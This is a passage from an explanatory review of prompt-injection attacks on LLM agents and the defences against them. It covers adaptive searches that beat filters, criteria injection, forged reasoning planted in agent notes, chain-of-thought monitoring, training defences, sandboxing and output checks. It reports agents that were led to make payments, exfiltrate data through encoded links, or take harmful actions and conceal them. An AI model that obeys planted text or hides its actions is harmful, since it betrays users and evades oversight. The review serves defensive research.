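The optimised attacks weren't especially strong. Geng and colleagues found it hard to make a text both effective and inconspicuous, so they optimised their last attack only to be inconspicuous. Their optimised texts succeeded 62% of the time without a filter, compared with 96% for an ordinary optimised attack on the same task. The attack on SONAR targeted only one of its signals, so the others could still catch the command. Datta and colleagues accept that attackers with full knowledge of the system might do better.

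Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of optimisation unreliable for text and recommend methods that rewrite attacks in ordinary language. A failed optimisation may therefore reflect a poor attack more than a good filter. DataFilter also passed its developers' hand-written test, but the search later broke it. If an outside team ran the same search against PISanitizer and SONAR, the results would be much better evidence of whether those filters hold against adaptive attackers.

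### Does it help to combine detectors?

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports small tests of an open-source set of detectors. One detector compares text with known attack phrases and their synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced the key words with synonyms missing from its list. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style but ignores texts under 100 tokens. It caught all 20 long attacks and none of the shortened ones.

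The full set of detectors still blocked all 20 of the shortened attacks, and it blocked 14 of them with its main classifier switched off, so one detector can catch attacks that another misses. But the attacker had adapted to only one detector, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several detectors at once. Combining detectors probably makes attacks harder without stopping an attacker who can test against the whole set.

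### Is such an informed attacker realistic?

Wang and colleagues call an attacker who knows the whole system and its defences an "unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". Nasr and colleagues follow the usual rule in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and would not call it secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it.

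Nasr and colleagues have the better case on what attackers know about a defence. The DataFilter model is public, so anyone can download it and test attacks against it. Secrecy may also protect less than developers hope. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama-3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

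The objection has more force when applied to feedback. The search used the agent's responses to tune each text to a particular user request. An attacker who plants text on a web page often won't know what the user will ask, what the system prompt says or whether the attack worked. The attacker could practise on a copy of the agent, but the copy might differ from the real one. The 83% figure shows that an automated search can find texts that beat DataFilter in most of the cases tested, but it doesn't predict how often an attack without this information would succeed.

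The two sides also have different uses in mind. The operator of a low-stakes summariser may mostly want to block common attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for that. An agent that can make payments gives attackers a reason to set up a copy of the defended system and run a long search for an attack that works.

### What persistence adds

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can succeed by trying often enough. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

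1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A filter with a 0.2% failure rate would reduce the chance over 100 attempts to 18%, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 86%.

In the contest, attackers still beat PromptGuard when it protected GPT-5 Mini at its low reasoning setting, although only 1.0% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The success rate per attempt is also a poor way to compare defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, a difference that may reflect who took part and how hard they tried more than the detector's effect.

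Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can help either side:

- Sending the same text again gains nothing if the filter always gives it the same result.
- Some targets may be much harder than others. If half the targets fail 4% of the time and half never fail, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts on a random target succeed only 49% of the time.
- An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the chance with every attempt, so the formula may underestimate the risk.

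The automated search showed the last two effects. It improved quickly at first, then usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, well before its limit of 800.

Limiting attempts can therefore help a lot. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, a limit of ten attempts reduces the attacker's overall chance from 87% to 18%. Munirathinam describes software that takes a more flexible approach and becomes stricter with a source that keeps sending borderline text. In one test, after ten inputs that fell just short of triggering an alarm, it blocked a later input from the same source even though the detector's confidence score for that input was lower.

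Such limits count only the attempts the defender can see. They don't stop an attacker from practising on a private copy, and an attacker with many web pages or email accounts can spread attempts among them. The limits work best when the attacker can't reproduce the real system, perhaps because its tools or instructions are private, and has to test against it directly.

### Few adaptive tests target the chain of thought

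Only one of the adaptive tests described here deliberately targeted a model's written reasoning. Zhan and colleagues attacked a Vicuna agent that wrote a short thought before each action, and they optimised most of their attacks on it to make this thought begin with a decision to use the attacker's tool. When the agent's model had received extra training against injections, the attack often produced the intended thought without the harmful tool call. Vicuna wrote thoughts only because it was prompted to, so it is a poor stand-in for a model trained to reason at length.

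The other tests mostly measured whether the agent took a forbidden action or produced the attacker's chosen output. None included a search for forged reasoning, a false decision rule or a decoy problem that could get past a filter. The attack on DataSentinel came closest. One of its successful texts instructed the model to treat an email's mood as a sign of whether it was spam. This resembles criteria injection, but the text also openly gave the model a new task.

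Visible reasoning could make such a search easier, because an attacker can see where an attempt went wrong. Contest participants had this advantage. Companies remove it when they hide their models' full chains of thought, although an attacker can still practise on an open-weight model.

An attacker may not need to search for a way past some filters. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer can't stop text that misleads a model without giving an instruction, such as a false claim that a software package is the best. An attacker who knows this can plant a claim instead of a command, as in the *PIArena* tests described earlier. PISanitizer's 0–4% failure rate against adaptive commands is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a false rule that a model takes into its reasoning.

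## What protects the reasoning when a filter misses?

When planted text gets past a filter, the model reads it with the rest of the prompt. The model may still recognise that the text has no authority. If it doesn't, ordinary software can limit what the model does next.

### Does more reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it acts may detect that a web page contains instructions directed at it. Early results supported this idea. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better, though not all, when they used more computation for reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open-weight reasoning models also tended to resist prompt injection better when they generated more reasoning tokens.

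Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the others, but the results varied greatly by type of attack:

| Attack | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 30.8% | 63.0% |
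| Optimised string added to a request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Harmful web code | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall advantage of three points depends on how many tests of each type the researchers included. If all seven types counted equally, the reasoning models would do slightly worse, at 45.1% against 44.4%. Only 6 of the 35 tests covered prompt injection, and the attacks came from the user, not from a document. The paired models also differed in more than reasoning; the Llama models, for example, had 70 billion and 49 billion parameters.

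Reasoning can also make a successful attack more convincing. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave three invented CVs to a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. The weakest candidate had only worked as a supermarket cashier, but his CV contained hidden text telling the model to recommend him. Both versions recommended him. The standard model credited him with Python experience, which a recruiter could disprove by reading the CV. The reasoning model argued that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. This is harder to refute because his CV did show that he was a native speaker.

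When Wirth used more convoluted instructions, the reasoning model's letter included the words "reframed as", which exposed the trick. The study reports no success rates, so it doesn't show how often either failure happens.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. It used AgentDojo tasks and an injection that posed as a message from the user. An attack counted as successful even if the agent only partly carried it out, for instance by paying the attacker but using the wrong subject line.

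| Agent and tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, all four sets of tasks | 42% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning helped both Qwen3 models, but it made Gemini more vulnerable and Nemotron far more so. The cause is unclear from the experiments, and all five agents started from task histories that Qwen3-8B had written, which may have affected the other models. Even so, an operator can't assume that reasoning will protect a particular model without testing it. More reasoning also takes more time and compute, which slowdown attacks exploit.

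### When does an agent decide to obey?

Jia and colleagues also measured when the decision happens. They replayed each task up to the moment the agent read the injection, then let it continue several times from there. If p is the chance that the agent obeys from a given starting point, and ȳ is the overall rate of obedience, the share of the outcome already settled at that moment is

V = Var(p) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

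Suppose agents obey the injection half the time overall. If they always obey from half of the starting points and never from the rest, V is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, and the outcome is fixed once the agent has read the injection. If they have a 50% chance of obeying from every starting point, V is 0, and the outcome depends entirely on what happens after that.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so reasoning moved part of the decision into the chain of thought. On banking tasks, the outcome was 66% settled when the model read the injection, 78% settled after 30% of its reasoning and 87% settled after 70%.

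Software that monitors the chain of thought therefore has some time to intervene, but it needs a capable model. After 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o did little better than chance at predicting which runs from the same starting point would obey. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning came much closer to the best possible prediction.

Sometimes the chain of thought contains no warning. In one run, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the injected request to change a password, but the agent still changed it. So did all four copies that continued from the middle of its reasoning.

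Copies like these can also serve as a defence. Jia and colleagues let four copies of an agent continue from the same point and had GPT-5 judge whether their tool calls followed a planted instruction. This came within 0.01–0.04 of the best possible AUROC. Each check requires four extra continuations and four judgements, plus a safe copy of the environment when the harmful action comes several steps later. The method judges tool calls, so it would probably miss a false summary or a wrong spam verdict.

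### Training the model to separate instructions from data

StruQ and SecAlign, the two trained defences that criteria injection partly defeated, place instructions and data between special delimiters. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that a filter removes any copies of those delimiters from the data before the model reads it, so both defences include a small sanitiser.

They differ in what the model learns. Suppose a user asks for a program that tests for prime numbers, and someone has added a question about dinosaurs to the data. Let x be the whole input, y₊ the program and y₋ an answer about dinosaurs. StruQ trains the model to make the right response more likely:

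L = −log p(y₊ | x)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is too weak because the model never learns which response to avoid. SecAlign uses both responses in a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log(p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x))])

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the preference. The loss falls as the program becomes more likely relative to the answer about dinosaurs.

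On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% without reducing utility, while StruQ let through more than half of the optimised attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) independently tested the released models with more varied tasks and injections, and the results were much less favourable. On a scale from 0 to 1, optimised attacks scored above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them.

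MetaSecAlign, a later model built with an improved SecAlign, also did badly against the automated search by Nasr and colleagues.

This training adds little work once the model is running, but for closed models only the developer can do it. According to Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, OpenAI used a related method in GPT-4o mini to train it to prioritise higher-ranked instructions. *RAISED* (2026) presents a newer training method for agents and describes it as an addition to access control, sandboxing and limited permissions, not a substitute for them.

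### Training the reasoning itself

Other methods train the chain of thought directly. *ReasAlign* (2026) uses example chains in which the model extracts useful information from outside data, identifies any conflicting instruction and continues with the user's task. This suits injected commands, but the model might not identify a false definition of spam as an attack, because the definition doesn't conflict with a request to filter spam.

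*Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recover from corrupted reasoning. The training examples contain a warning label when the input looks suspicious and a pair of labels around any harmful steps. The model then earns rewards for using the labels properly and for reaching the correct answer.

Xue and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker puts worked examples in the system prompt, rather than planting text in a web page. The examples link a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, to a useless extra step. When the trigger appears in a question, the model adds that step and gets the answer wrong. The tests didn't cover forged reasoning in tool results, false criteria or decoy problems.

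Thought Purity training had a small effect on reasoning models, even against the attack it was designed to stop. On school maths problems, it reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 62.8% to 58.9%. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the success rate fell by one to four percentage points in seven and rose by four in the other. Accuracy on clean questions changed little. The attack's success rate fell much more for an ordinary Llama model on one dataset, from 68.5% to 22.8%. For reasoning models, the gains are too small to make Thought Purity a strong second layer, and there are other attacks it doesn't cover.

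### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal values can reveal an attack that doesn't show in its text. One signal is the Focus Score, which measures how much attention the model pays to the user's original instruction. Liu and colleagues found that it dropped under criteria injection on all three of their tasks. The drop was smaller than under attacks that gave commands, but attacked inputs could still be separated from clean ones. This is promising because criteria injection contains no change of goal for a filter to find.

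However, Liu and colleagues compared score distributions without testing a working detector, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. AttentionTracker, a detector based on the same score, flagged every long document in the PISanitizer tests, including the clean ones. Perhaps long documents draw attention away from the instruction even when nobody has tampered with them. A useful detector would need different thresholds for different document lengths and tasks.

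Attention can also show which words to remove. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) present Rennervate, another sanitiser, but one that uses the protected model's own attention. It scores how suspicious each token of the outside data is from how the model's first response tokens attend to it, then averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. It deletes tokens that look injected and reports an attack if it finds a long enough run of them. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences across five models.

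Hidden states provide a different signal. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, developed AEGIS, which looks for the direction that best separates instructions from ordinary information. At each layer, this direction is proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

where μ_I and μ_K are the average hidden states for instructions and information, and Σ describes how the hidden states of instructions vary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the influence of features that change with wording. Each layer then votes on whether the text contains an instruction.

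If N layers vote, each has a false-alarm rate of at most b, and a fraction q of them must agree, the paper gives this upper limit for the combined rate:

exp(−2N(q − b)²)

If each of 20 layers has a 10% false-alarm rate and half must agree, the formula limits the overall false-alarm rate to about 0.17%. This assumes that the layers make roughly independent mistakes, which is doubtful because every layer processes the same text and builds on the layer before it. Tests provide better evidence than the formula, with a false-alarm rate below 1% on ordinary tasks. However, AEGIS is designed to detect the intent to command, so it would probably miss a false rule that gives no order.

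The role probes described earlier have a similar purpose, but a developer who can detect a role may still not know how to stop the attack. On AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues reduced attack success by editing hidden states at the injected text or just before the agent acted. Edits at random positions did little. The effective edits transferred poorly between input channels, so a correction developed for emails might not work on web pages. Jia and colleagues found that probes predicted an agent's decision no earlier than a simple classifier applied to its words.

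All these signals require access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model usually can't use them.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Software can limit an agent's actions without having to detect whether anyone has misled the agent. Suppose a resident asks for a summary of the council's page on bin collections. Before fetching the page, the software can list the actions this task requires, which are one web request and a written reply. If text on the page then leads the agent to try to email a file, the software blocks the email because emailing was not on the list.

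A stricter design uses separate models for planning and reading. One model plans the actions from the resident's request alone, so planted text can't add a step to the plan. Another reads the page, has no tools, and returns only the values that the plan needs.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, list CaMeL, FIDES and Progent among the systems that enforce fixed rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. They write that reported results for such systems show almost no successful attacks on benchmarks like AgentDojo, but that adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences of this kind.

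The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the software doesn't have enough information to set the actions in advance. The rules also don't check facts, so a false price can still appear in a permitted summary.

Sandboxes restrict the agent's environment rather than its plan. In one attack that Illendula and colleagues tested, the agent had to connect to an outsider's server. A sandbox that blocked connections to unknown servers would have stopped it, however convincing the forged reasoning was. Their other attack uploaded altered code to an internal server, which is harder to block because a coding agent may have good reason to upload code there.

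Illendula and colleagues also recommend auditing tool calls and alerting the user to unusual ones, such as a sudden network connection while the agent is summarising a document. The agent's own account isn't enough, because it often didn't mention the injection. Nguyen and colleagues found that explicit refusals were rare across 41,824 attack runs, so an operator who waited for the agent to object would miss most attacks.

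Asking the user to confirm risky actions has a similar weakness if the model writes the request. Wirth's reasoning model produced a persuasive case for the wrong candidate, and a misled agent might write a persuasive case for the wrong payment. It is safer for ordinary code to display the recipient and the amount exactly as they appear in the tool call. The user still has to notice a wrong recipient, which gets harder when an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day.

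### Checking whether a step really happened

Attackers can also plant forged reasoning in an agent's saved notes. For example, a false note that the agent has already verified a source might make the agent skip the check. Rahman and Kim tested SENTINEL, a filter that looks for suspicious wording in such notes. It stopped all the obvious forgeries, but after the researchers reworded them, GPT-4o followed 295 of 300 without the filter and all 300 with it.

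Their own defence ignores the notes and keeps a separate log of safety checks that the agent has carried out. Only trusted code can write to the log. Each entry carries a verification code, calculated with a secret key k:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(action, subject, step number, mᵢ₋₁)

Because each code depends on the one before it, an attacker who lacks the key can't insert or change an entry without breaking the chain. When the agent tries to skip a check, the software looks for a matching entry and runs the check if it finds none.

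None of the 300 reworded forgeries succeeded against this defence on any of the three models. The defence also never blocked a legitimate skip, whereas SENTINEL wrongly blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations. With a realistically sized log, the extra processing took about 0.12% as long as one call to the model.

The three models were fairly old, but the result should hold for newer ones because the log doesn't depend on the model's judgement. However, the log protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. It also records only that a check ran, not whether the answer was right, so it wouldn't show that a false web page had misled the check.

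### Checking the output in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. This was a direct attack by a user, but an output check works the same way wherever the attack comes from.

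Defences that relied on the model all failed within 300 rounds. Input sanitisation, which combined a list of known attack patterns with a classifier, was the first to allow a critical leak, in round 39. The only configurations that held used ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they ran two such configurations three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run, which should make 30,000. The published total may refer to only one configuration.

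The result is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the scoring checked for almost the same thing. The filter blocked replies that copied text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted a leak only when it found a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase copied exactly. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, both could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Six of the seven researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products.

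An exact-match check is still worth having because it takes little compute and an attacker's instructions can't make it ignore a match. It works best on known secrets, since the software has a complete list of strings that must never appear. The check should also scan the chain of thought if outsiders can read it.

When a judgement is wrong, the software has nothing comparable to search for. "Not spam" is a normal output from a spam filter, and code can identify it as wrong only if it already has the right answer. Software can partly check some judgements, for example by adding up an invoice again or comparing the bin subscription with an official price list. It can't check in this way whether an email is deceptive or whether a candidate suits a job.

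### Published rates and real products

OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. Deep and colleagues note that OWASP also recommends output filtering as the main control against leaked prompts.

The largest public test suggests that leading models still need such controls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it as the rules required. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a real outside attacker usually can't.

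Even at the lowest success rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that beat less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. A model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did, so buying a more capable model won't necessarily protect against these attacks.

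Researchers have also found weaknesses in products that people use. Deep and colleagues cite ShadowPrompt, a flaw reported in March 2026 in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Simply visiting a malicious page could inject a prompt and expose the user's data. Rahman and Kim cite a case in which manipulated context led a working cryptocurrency agent to redirect funds. Both accounts are evidence that injected text can control real systems, but they don't show whether it did so through forged reasoning or false criteria, because neither reports what the models wrote in their chains of thought.

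An earlier attack on Slack's AI assistant shows that the choice of output check matters. As Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, an attacker posted an instruction in a public channel, and the assistant retrieved it together with a private message that a user had asked about. The assistant then wrote a link containing the encoded private information, and clicking the link sent that information to the attacker. A search for the exact private text would have missed the encoded version, but code that allowed links only to approved websites would have blocked the link without decoding anything.
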